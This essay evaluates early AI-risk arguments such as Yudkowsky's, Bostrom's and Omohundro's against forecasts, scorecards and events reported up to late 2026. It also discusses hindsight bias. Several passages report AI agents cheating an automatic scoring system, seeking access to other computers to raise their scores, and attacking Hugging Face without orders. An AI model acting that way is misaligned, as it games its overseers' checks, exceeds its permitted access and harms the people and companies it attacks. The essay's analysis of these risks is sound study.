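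In early 2026, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, by the cognitive scientist Marcus, quoted the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the doomers' forecasts had been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock's strongest criticism was that the doomers had expected politicians to respond predictably and sensibly to careful arguments, and so had never considered what an impulsive government might do with a technology they had described as the key to history. This criticism also applies to some early texts, which paid much more attention to a machine's goals than to who would own it.

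Marcus included a passage of his from 2025 that listed the failings of language models and said he could hardly find a domain where they acted "truly" without human intervention. A few months after he published it, hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. That doesn't refute his main forecast, that AGI would not arrive within two or three years, but it shows that sceptics' claims can go out of date as quickly as the doomers' dates did.

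By September the mood had reversed. The Nation compared the incidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one probably has many more. Its best reason for alarm was that outsiders had uncovered several of the incidents, so the laboratories evidently didn't fully control their own agents or know everything the agents had done. The magazine also challenged the objection, which it associates with the computer scientist Cal Newport and the linguist Emily Bender, that frightening stories about AI are a form of advertising. Jacob Coxon, who was among those raising the alarm that month, had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. The Nation asked how that could be good marketing for Anthropic.

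Prospect returned to the sceptical side in October with a different argument. It accepted that AI was already doing harm and could do much more, for instance by spreading disinformation or displacing jobs. But it objected that the industry had been allowed to define the danger as extinction, and that journalists believed the industry because it builds the technology. Regulation designed for an imagined future, it argued, might then leave the companies' present power alone. This is a serious reason to be careful about whose warnings get attention, but it is hardly evidence that the warnings are false, since a claim that serves someone's interests can still be true.

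In November, Mother Jones reported that people who fear an AI takeover were more alarmed than ever. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He was speaking for himself, and the magazine noted that most people even in this community expected extreme risks a few years later. It also gave the other side's best reasons, which were that recent gains in capability depended on huge increases in spending and computing power that might not continue, and that results on simulated tests were easier to find than effects in the real world.

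Within 15 months, the same warnings went from being called "wrong" to being treated as urgent. These commentators' verdicts changed mainly because the news changed, not because they had found an overlooked flaw or strength in a paper from 2008.

### What forecasters expect now

Estimates of "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, vary enormously. Harford (2026) calls the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and records the accuracy of their predictions, reports much lower numbers. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050.

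The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's report on a Bloomberg article, which is also the source of the remaining figures. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
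| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Forecasters made these estimates in the spring of 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so they may give higher ones now. Their estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid AI progress.

Other surveys have produced higher numbers, partly because they asked about different things. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median estimate was 10 percent for extinction or extreme disempowerment. That question covers more outcomes than the institute's, since people could lose control of their future without a tenth of them dying. A panel of 272 experts run by MIT researchers gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of more than 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI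 Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

Even the institute's definition is broader than the early writers' prediction. Its forecasters considered engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as well as an AI that turns on humanity. One of them thought the most plausible routes to so many deaths would involve human decisions. So the chance of the kind of catastrophe Yudkowsky described must be lower than the total.

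A more basic objection is that all these numbers are guesses. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* compares them to a claim that aliens have an 80 percent chance of landing within ten years. Anyone would ask for the evidence behind that number, and there is no tested method for calculating the risk of extinction. The essay doesn't object to forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises the institute's expert panel. The objection also applies to very low estimates, because 0.1 percent seems no easier to justify than 10 percent.

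If the experts' 5 percent estimate is about right, anyone who predicted in 2009 that catastrophe was nearly certain was badly overconfident, but it was sensible to call it a risk worth serious study. It therefore matters whether a grader treats an old text as a prediction or as a warning about a risk, though the forecasts don't settle whether the catastrophe will happen.

### No deadline

The early writers didn't say how long we would have to wait to see whether their warnings came true. Some later warnings are easier to check. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes two works from 2025 whose authors expected superintelligence to destroy humanity or make it obsolete within about a decade. By contrast, Bostrom wrote in 2003 only that the chance of superintelligence arriving within the lifetimes of some people then alive was not negligible.

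An invented example shows how much the missing date matters. Suppose a reader at the end of 2009 gave 50 percent credence to the claim that an AI catastrophe would happen within the next 20 years, with every year equally likely. By the end of 2026, 17 years have passed without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 3 in 20, or 15 percent, if the claim was true, and 100 percent if it was false. The reader's credence should therefore fall from 50 percent to 0.15/(0.15 + 1), or about 13 percent.

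If the claim had allowed 90 years, the chance of 17 quiet years would have been 73 in 90, or 81 percent, and the same calculation would lower the reader's credence only to about 45 percent. In reality it should fall even less, because the early writers expected the danger to come from machines far more capable than those of 2010 or 2015, and both sides would have predicted quiet years before such machines existed.

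### The bug that people fixed

A warning that names a date can still be hard to score if people act on it. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and other systems might fail at the turn of the century. Governments and companies spent, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong when the new year came.

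People have disagreed ever since about what this showed. Some took it as proof that the warnings had been exaggerated, while many of the engineers said things had gone well because of their repairs. The quiet new year can't settle the disagreement, because it was likely either way. Suppose it had a 90 percent chance of happening if the danger was real and the repairs were good, and a 95 percent chance if the danger was small. The likelihood ratio would be 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which is so close to 1 that the outcome is almost worthless as evidence for either view.

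The sceptics had a better argument. They pointed to countries such as Italy and South Korea that had prepared much less and also had few serious problems. If the danger was real, there should have been serious failures where repairs had not been made. If a real danger left only a 20 percent chance of a quiet new year in those countries, the likelihood ratio would be 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which is strong evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. The engineers could answer that those countries depended less on old computers, or used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. If that raises the 20 percent to 70, the ratio is about 0.74 and the evidence is weak again. The dispute has lasted because it depends on that probability, and nobody can rerun the year 2000 without the repairs to measure it.

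The same problem could arise with AI. If laboratories and governments take expensive precautions and no catastrophe follows, sceptics will say that there was never any danger, and supporters of the precautions will say that they worked. The most useful evidence would again come from places where protection was weak. OpenAI ran the July test with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do, so the agents' behaviour there is better evidence about claim 3 than a year of good behaviour by chatbots would be, though it isn't evidence of how much damage such agents would do outside a test.

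Nobody can yet give precautions much credit for the absence of a catastrophe, though, because AI systems were too weak to cause one for most of the years since 2009.

### Looking back from a world that survived

During the Cold War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that nuclear weapons would lead to either human extinction, a return to barbarism after a terrible war, or a world government. None of the three has happened. Some people see a lesson for AI in this, because Russell's argument sounded convincing, but predicting that things would stay much as they were would have been more accurate.

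Others object that the comparison is unfair because only survivors can make it. If the war Russell predicted had come, nobody would be alive to credit him. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for someone to observe anything also limit what they can observe.

Russell's argument as he stated it fails despite the objection. Two of his three futures had survivors, who would live either under a world government or in the ruins. We do neither, so he must have left out a possibility. But the objection does have force when applied to a weaker version of his claim, in which nuclear war was merely very likely.

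In a thought experiment about 100 worlds like ours at the start of the Cold War, a pessimistic theory predicts that 80 are destroyed, 10 form a world government and 10 survive without one. An optimistic theory predicts that 5 are destroyed, 10 form a world government and 85 survive without one. An outside visitor who picks a world at random and finds that it survived without a world government should shift strongly towards the optimistic theory, by a likelihood ratio of 85/10, or 8.5.

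The inhabitants of these worlds can only find themselves in one that survived. On the pessimistic theory, 10 of the 20 surviving worlds (50 percent) have no world government. On the optimistic theory, 85 of the 95 surviving worlds (about 89 percent) have none. If the inhabitants should compare only the surviving worlds, the likelihood ratio falls from 8.5 to about 1.8. Philosophers disagree about which calculation the inhabitants should use, so the same history could be strong or weak evidence that the danger was small. Fear of nuclear war may also have helped prevent one. If so, Russell's example also has the same problem as the year-2000 bug.

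This weakens the popular argument that we should doubt warnings about AI because every past prediction of human extinction has failed. Anyone alive to check would find the same record, however good the predictions had been, so it is a poor base rate for new warnings. Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, because survivors can check them. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, and the incidents of 2026 killed no one.

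### When the people who warn also build

A warning can also help bring about the danger it describes. The blogger henryaj considers this possibility in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, written after the journalist Dylan Matthews admitted he had been wrong to dismiss AI risk. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, both worried about AI early on. They helped invent a way to train language models on human ratings of their answers. They intended it as a safety technique, but it also made the models useful enough to sell. Amodei then pushed OpenAI to train much larger models when many of his colleagues doubted this would work.

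Marcus blames the warnings themselves for part of the race. He argues that by telling everyone language models would soon change the world, the doomers gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that national survival depended on the technology. Both accounts depend on what would have happened otherwise, and henryaj concedes that perhaps all of it would have happened anyway. Other people had strong commercial reasons to build the same systems.

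A prediction can come true because people believed it. If a man announces that a healthy bank is about to collapse, its customers may panic and withdraw their money, and the bank may then collapse even though nothing about its finances supported his prediction. Similarly, if people build dangerous AI sooner because they read warnings about it, the early writers deserve less credit for foreseeing that somebody would build it. Their other claims are not affected in the same way. For example, whether most goals give a machine reasons to seek resources doesn't depend on who built the machine or why.

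Christiano and Amodei wrote none of the four early texts, so their careers are weak evidence of how good those arguments were. But the idea of building AI in order to make it safe was present from the beginning. Bostrom had recommended developing superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, and Yudkowsky's institute was named after the goal of creating it.

### What different futures would show

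Later events could still settle a lot, if people can find out why they happened. In the table, "superhuman AI" means AI that outperforms people in nearly every field.

| Possible future | Claims 1 to 5 | The predicted catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls for many decades, well short of superhuman AI | Claim 1 looks much weaker. The other claims remain largely untested for very powerful machines. | It doesn't happen, but mainly because nobody could build the machine that the warning was about. |
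| Superhuman AI arrives, developers take few precautions, and decades pass without serious harm | Claim 1 is true. The strong version of claim 2 is probably false, or else claims 3 and 4 exaggerated the difficulty. | This is the best evidence survivors could have that the danger was small. |
| Superhuman AI arrives under strict safeguards, and no catastrophe follows | Claim 1 is true. Tests with weaker safeguards would be the main evidence on claims 2 to 4. Claim 5 fails if people had time to correct serious mistakes. | The dispute over the year-2000 bug repeats itself. |
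| Governments stop development before anyone builds superhuman AI | The evidence stays roughly where it was when development stopped. | Nobody can tell whether the warning prevented it or was mistaken. |
| An AI system pursues its own goal, escapes control and kills a large part of humanity | Claims 2 to 4 gain strong support. Claim 1 gains support only if the system was superhuman, and claim 5 only if the change was too fast to correct. | The warning is vindicated. How much confidence it deserved in 2009 is still a separate matter. |
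| People deliberately use obedient AI to kill a large part of humanity | Claims 2 to 4 gain almost no support, because the AI did what its users wanted. | A catastrophe happens, but a different one from the loss of control that the early writers feared. |
| AI causes human extinction | The claims may be true, but nobody is left to check them. | It happens, and nobody can record that the warning was right. |

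## How have people scored the early claims?

Journalists' verdicts followed the news, but a few people went back to the old texts and graded them item by item. Readers can check and dispute each item, which makes these scorecards more useful than a headline. However, most of the grading covers Yudkowsky, and much of it concerns statements outside the five claims. Getting dates wrong doesn't show that someone's argument about goals is bad.

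### Yudkowsky's early dates

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, responded with six examples of what he considered dramatic overconfidence. He asked whether Yudkowsky's estimate deserved more weight than those of other people who had thought hard about the subject. Garfinkel himself put the chance that AI would destroy humanity or its future this century at a few percent, which he called extremely high.

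The early claims that failed most clearly were predictions of dates. In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, able to build things atom by atom, would arrive no later than 2010. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to come first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither technology appeared by the dates he gave.

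Garfinkel's other examples are harder to score. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to find a few deep insights, after which its AI would improve itself and far surpass the rest of the world. Garfinkel thought the reasons for such an extreme forecast were weak even then, and that the huge amounts of computing power and data behind modern AI were evidence against it. He also objected that Yudkowsky had put the chance of doom at about 50 percent by the early 2010s, when the argument still had serious gaps. In 2016 Yudkowsky emphasized the expected utility theorem, which Omohundro had also used, and Garfinkel thought it supported much less than Yudkowsky claimed. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account.

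Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. This limits what the list can show, because a forecaster with 20 bad predictions out of 200 could supply six embarrassing examples, and so could one with 150. Garfinkel later said he had used the first examples that came to mind. He conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky, and said he might drop the example about the utility theorem.

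One forecast also looks more extreme in Garfinkel's main text than in his notes. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. According to a footnote, Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right except for the final stage, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected it to take some years to bring the AI to the critical point. That forecast is still extraordinary, but it is milder than the one a reader who skipped the footnote would score.

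The objections to the list were strong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's school essays, because Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999 and has disowned what he wrote before 2003. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had labelled the 2001 date only a guess. Another commenter answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a forecaster's record. That seems right, although a forecaster who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel kept the example because it resembled the later warning so closely. In both cases Yudkowsky thought a new technology would soon kill everyone, and he devoted his working life to preventing it.

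Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different objection, that people who open up a new subject have to make large claims with little evidence, so for them "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Critics with a clean record may never have made a forecast. Ngo added that hindsight bias makes it hard to see how much worse most of us, in Yudkowsky's position, would have done at inventing the arguments. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but replied that originality doesn't make someone's probabilities accurate. He noted that people can be early because they are more confident than the evidence justifies.

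Even the credit for originality needs checking. Another commenter found a December 1998 message on a public mailing list in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent system choose its own morality. Bostrom replied with claim 2, that a system could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally. To his credit, Yudkowsky had changed his mind by the time he drafted his chapter in 2006, but a grader who remembers only the chapter would not know that he had once taken the opposing side.

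Garfinkel's list is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's dates and his expressions of near-certainty. It is much less relevant to claims 2 to 4, because we can infer almost nothing about a superintelligence's goals from how many years it takes somebody to build it.

### Three points to two

The blogger 1a3orn tried to avoid picking convenient examples by grading both sides of a single debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023) covers about 700 pages of argument, from blog posts in 2008 to an in-person debate in 2011 and essays up to 2013. "FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for a jump in one AI's abilities that takes weeks or hours and leaves everyone else far behind. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but he thought many AI systems and their owners would share in that growth.

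1a3orn looked for statements that had strong evidence for or against them by 2023, then considered whose followers would have been more surprised by events. Five of the statements seemed fairly easy to judge.

Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky dismissed most of it as "bogus", and modern language models do far more without it. He was also closer to right about whether AI would come before brain emulations, detailed scans of human brains running on computers. 1a3orn counted this as only a small win, because both men had been very unsure about timing.

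Hanson did better on whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that every project had its own design, and he expected sharing to be difficult even between systems of the same design. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then settle on one. AI roughly followed that pattern, and most leading language models now use the transformer, a type of neural network. Engineers also routinely reuse what one model has learned in another. For much the same reason, Hanson won the related question of whether an improvement to one AI would help others.

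The last of the five items was computing power. Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. The deep learning boom is usually dated from 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger image-recognition network than had been practical before. The computing power used by the biggest projects then doubled about every six months until 2020. Yudkowsky later argued that researchers used so much hardware because they hadn't found better methods. He could be right, since nobody can rule out that a human-level program could run on an old desktop. But anyone who relied on his estimate would have been very surprised by how much computing power AI projects used over the following decade.

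The debate has no official scoring system. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson came out a little ahead, but that weighting the topics differently could put the two men level or Hanson far in front.

| How the five items count | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| One point each | 2 | 3 |
| Cyc counts double | 3 | 3 |
| Computing power counts double | 2 | 4 |
| The two items on sharing count as one | 2 | 2 |

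We can't tell from the debate which row to use. 1a3orn thought computing power should count for somewhat more than Cyc. That is reasonable, but people know how important computing power was because they have seen what happened.

The cut-off date also affects the scores. Hanson's clearest statement on hardware was that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. He cited IBM Watson's 2011 win on a television quiz, so he must have written this after 2009. Yudkowsky's estimate about desktops dates from the original exchange in 2008. A grader who counts only statements made by the end of 2009 should therefore still mark Yudkowsky down, but give Hanson less credit.

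Some claims could not be graded. In 2017 a program called AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI could do without accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models were later evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. 1a3orn didn't think either man had been clear enough to claim victory.

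Yudkowsky has also said that he argued during the debate that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", and that general systems such as GPT-3 proved him more than right. 1a3orn searched the collected text for the relevant words and didn't find the argument, though Yudkowsky did make some similar ones. He may have made it elsewhere, or this may be an ordinary case of memory distortion.

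His defenders can misremember too. Habryka said Christiano had judged Hanson's predictions in the debate to be particularly bad. Christiano corrected him, saying that only Hanson's dates had looked bad and that Hanson had done better on whether progress would be gradual and widely spread. Habryka then amended his comment.

A reviewer of 1a3orn's work compared this kind of forecasting to astrology, because astrologers are good at writing things that readers later take for correct predictions. If people still argue about whether a forecast came true after the evidence is in, it may never have been much of a forecast. This criticism is fair for the items that 1a3orn couldn't judge, but too harsh for those about Cyc and computing power, where most readers would probably agree with the verdict.

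Even a decisive win for Hanson would count mainly against the version of claim 5 in which a single project gets far ahead of everyone else, because he and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to transform the economy very quickly.

### Asking Claude

In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, had Anthropic's Claude models grade four documents. He asked how accurate or prescient the documents seemed and which of their claims were most clearly false. He also told the models to check their own findings and correct any mistakes.

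Only two of the four documents, Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper, date from before 2010. Muehlhauser summarized the assessment of Yudkowsky's chapter as mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. He gave the same summary for Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*. He reported that some of the drives in Omohundro's paper had now appeared, although AI systems had not turned out as Omohundro expected. The fourth document was a 2013 conversation, and the main finding was that Yudkowsky had been both the most mistaken and the most prescient participant.

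*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* compares an example in Bostrom's book with modern practice, which shows what "wrong about the technology" means. Bostrom imagined a programmer who gives an AI a formal definition of success and leaves it to search for anything that satisfies the definition. The search might find a disastrous solution that nobody intended. Programmers today can describe what they want in ordinary language, and a model usually interprets it as they meant. The essay concludes that people who learned to fear AI from the older picture should now be somewhat less afraid, though it accepts that current systems could have hidden goals or escape control in other ways.

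The older picture is still partly accurate, however. The agents in OpenAI's July test could read ordinary language, but many still tried to fool the automatic scoring system. An automatic score is a formal definition of success, so Bostrom's worry applies to how developers test and train these models, even if it no longer applies to how people talk to them.

Muehlhauser's exercise has weaknesses as a test of how credible the arguments were at the time. The models had information about events up to 2026, and he chose the timing because an incident resembled the warnings. He said he had not vetted the assessments. Claude's training data probably included many later discussions of these documents, so its assessments may partly repeat other people's hindsight. Amodei took part in the 2013 conversation and now runs the company that makes Claude, which creates an apparent conflict of interest even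 if it did not affect the results.

The categories also favor the early writers, because "the shape of the problem" is a broad heading and broad descriptions are easier to match than specific ones. Muehlhauser asked about accuracy, and a text can be accurate without having given its first readers much reason to believe it.

### Did anyone say that machines wouldn't understand?

Claim 4 is that human values are hard to specify or instil. Whether language models are evidence against it depends on what the early writers thought the hard part was.

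Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's institute is now called. Its researchers had often cited the complexity of human values as a reason they would be hard to identify for a machine. Barnett quoted Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Yet GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, could already tell users which outcomes were good or bad about as well as an average person could. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected.

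Many readers took Barnett to mean that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values. He added a note at the top of his piece saying that this was the one conclusion he did not want readers to draw. He was writing about whether people could get a usable description of good outcomes from a machine. Such a description might serve as the goal for another system, whether or not the model that supplied it cared about anything.

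Yudkowsky and several others replied that describing good outcomes had never been the main difficulty. A chatbot can advise calling an ambulance for a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre, but this doesn't show that anyone can build a powerful machine that wants her to be safe. Some of the disagreement was over what "human values" meant. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked what is right. MIRI often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought much longer, and GPT-4's answers are poor evidence of that.

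The texts from before 2010 mostly support Yudkowsky's side, since neither his molecular smiling faces example nor Bostrom's 2003 paper depends on a machine that fails to understand people. Yudkowsky had also traced human values to human genes, and a person's genome takes less than a gigabyte to store, so he can hardly have thought that values were too complicated for a large computer to represent. Soares's remark is the most direct support for Barnett, but it came more than six years after the cut-off date.

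But if understanding human values was never the hard part, their complexity supports claim 4 less than the emphasis on complexity in the early writing suggests. And if complexity was supposed to make values hard to instil as well as to describe, it matters that a neural network picked up so much of them as a by-product of learning to predict text. Either way, Barnett's evidence should lower a reader's credence in claim 4 a little, but it falls well short of refuting it.

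Barnett went further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He accepted that GPT-4 might be hiding its real motives, or might predict moral judgements without caring about them. But he found it more plausible that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, and he thought this was significant evidence, though not proof, that later systems would be manageable too. The July attack is evidence against relying on this, because models tried to cheat on a test even though they can presumably explain what an honest test is.

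The two sides could score the same result very differently. Suppose a company sells a household robot that cleans well, never breaks anything valuable and lets its owner switch it off. Someone who thought the hard part was specifying human wishes should count this as major progress. Someone who thought the hard part was making a very powerful system care about those wishes could reply that the robot is too weak to profit from disobeying. Unless people say beforehand which result would change their minds, both can claim that the robot fits what they always believed.

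### The same test for the sceptics

Critics of the early arguments made predictions too. Gwern, a writer who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, recalls that many AI researchers of the 1990s thought human-level AI was centuries away, or assumed that any advanced AI would automatically share human morality. If that is accurate, the most common objections to claims 1 and 2 were poor. But this is one supporter's recollection, and Yudkowsky also made the assumption about morality in his 1998 message.

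The psychologist Steven Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. The two exchanged open letters in the autumn of 2026, after Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, dismissing such debates as a spectator sport, and explained why he thinks people exaggerate the danger of extinction.

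Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's misses. He said that in 2019, when GPT-2 was the leading language model, Pinker doubted there would be much further progress. In 2022 they disagreed about whether larger models would stop failing at simple tasks, such as adding one trophy to two others on a table. Alexander expected they would, and GPT-4 got the trophy problem right. In 2023 Pinker pointed out another elementary mistake and wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander countered with the news that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

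Pinker's record is bad by the standard Garfinkel applied to Yudkowsky. He repeatedly mistook a weakness of current models for a lasting limit, even though he could look at working language models, which Yudkowsky could not do in 2001. The standard also requires the same caution about the list of Pinker's claims, because an opponent picked the three examples. The 2023 remark was about the rate of improvement, so a model that improves doesn't by itself refute it. Pinker has at least admitted his main mistake in public.

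Pinker's arguments deserve separate grades. One is that intelligence isn't a single scale running from animals through people to superintelligence, because every system is good at some problems and bad at others. Hanania had suggested to him, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, that disputes about IQ encouraged people to imagine one scale for all minds and machines. Alexander answered with research in which one general factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also cited a 2017 joke paper, which Garfinkel co-wrote, arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

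The joke is a good answer to the objection to claim 1, but it doesn't address Pinker's further point that any system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. That point is a serious objection to claim 5, because waiting for experiments would slow each round of self-improvement.

Pinker's best-known objection is weaker. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had missed the argument about instrumental goals. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, has no wish to dominate anyone. IT之家 reports that Pinker repeated the objection in his 2026 letter, saying that doomsday scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a desire for dominance.

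*Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a better argument from Pinker, who complains that people worried about AI begin with a couple of assumptions and then reason abstractly, adding "one dubious assumption after another". Later events cannot refute this objection, because it concerns how much confidence a long argument deserves. A sceptic can therefore be badly wrong about what machines will do and still reasonably object to a credence of 99 percent.

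Others accept that AI has progressed but don't share the fear that it will kill us. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviewed Kaplan, a computer scientist who has suggested that artificial general intelligence may already be here. Kaplan nevertheless ranked extinction by AI alongside an alien invasion, and the Hugging Face attack hadn't changed his mind. He and Alexander largely agree about what AI can do, so another good test result for AI is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

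### The five claims in late 2026

Much of the newest evidence on the speed of change consists of statements by people who work on AI. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. The letter, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, adds that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Amodei gave this possibility and the July attack among his reasons for wanting to slow development. In November Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

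These people know things that outsiders don't, but they are making predictions. Wang was apparently reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis is one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and nobody had yet verified the proof. The verdicts below therefore rest more on what systems have done than on what their makers predict.

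| Claim | What the early writers argued | Evidence to late 2026 | Verdict | How far the verdict depends on interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines can far exceed human intelligence | Nothing about the human level would make progress stop there. | AI is far better than people at Go and has made striking progress in mathematics. It still does worse than people at some tasks. | Open, but leaning towards supported | Moderately. AI already beats people at many kinds of intellectual work, but Good's definition covers all of them. |
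| 2. Intelligence does not bring good values with it | A very capable system could have almost any goal, including a worthless one. | Capable agents attacked a company without orders. In conversation, models mostly respect ordinary moral limits. | Supported in the modest version, which is that good values are not automatic. Open in the strong version, which is that most powerful systems will lack them. | Heavily. The two versions need quite different evidence. |
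| 3. Most goals yield dangerous instrumental goals | Unless designers prevent it, a system will protect itself and gather resources. | Agents sought access to other computers in order to get a better score. Some also accepted their own failure to help the group. | Mixed | Considerably. Models may also have learned such behaviour from stories about AI, and nobody has tested "most goals". |
| 4. Human values are hard to specify or instil | A machine may pursue something other than what its makers meant, even if it understands them. | Language models describe human values well. Some still cheat when they could presumably explain why it is wrong. | Mixed. Describing values proved easier than many readers expected, while reliably instilling them remains unsolved. | Very heavily. The choice between "understand" and "care" can reverse the grade. |
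| 5. The change may be too fast to correct a mistake | Self-improvement could turn a gradual advance into a sudden one, perhaps within days. | AI is speeding up AI research, but progress has needed enormous amounts of hardware, and companies have had time to pause after incidents. | Open. The version with a small team and an ordinary computer looks contradicted so far. | Heavily. "Too fast" could mean days or a few years, and the claim is about machines more powerful than today's. |

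## How can later knowledge be kept out of the judgement?

Knowing about hindsight bias is apparently not enough to protect someone who wants to grade the five claims as a reader in 2009 should have graded them. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warning people about the bias "has no discernible effect", though he thought that helping them to reconstruct the earlier perspective might work. The evidence for any remedy is much thinner than the evidence for the bias.

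### Arguing for the other ending

The best-supported remedy is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 experiments, people read about scientific studies, and some of them also learned the results. Those who knew a result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if someone repeated the study. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bias shrank but did not disappear when Slovic and Fischhoff asked people to explain how the study could have produced the opposite result. The successful replication that FORRT lists covers only the first of the 1977 experiments, so it supports the existence of the bias but did not test the remedy.

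Roese and Vohs describe a similar result from 1988 with physicians, who read a patient's symptoms and considered competing diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease. After learning the correct diagnosis, some had to give a reason why each of the others might have been true. This also reduced hindsight bias without removing it. Medical training alone evidently hadn't prevented the bias, and the wider evidence on expertise is mixed. An early review of many experiments found less bias among experts, but a later and larger one found no relation between expertise and bias. An AI researcher who grades Omohundro's paper therefore shouldn't count on professional knowledge to prevent hindsight bias.

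Munnich and colleagues tested 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Each read short descriptions of four studies, such as one on whether watching television early in life delays language. Some participants also learned the results, with or without an explanation, and everyone had to explain how the opposite result could have happened. Knowing the result made little consistent difference to how surprising people found it or how likely they thought it was to recur. Munnich and colleagues suspected that explaining the opposite result had prevented the bias. That is plausible, but every participant did this, so the experiments can't show whether the four studies would have produced much bias without it.

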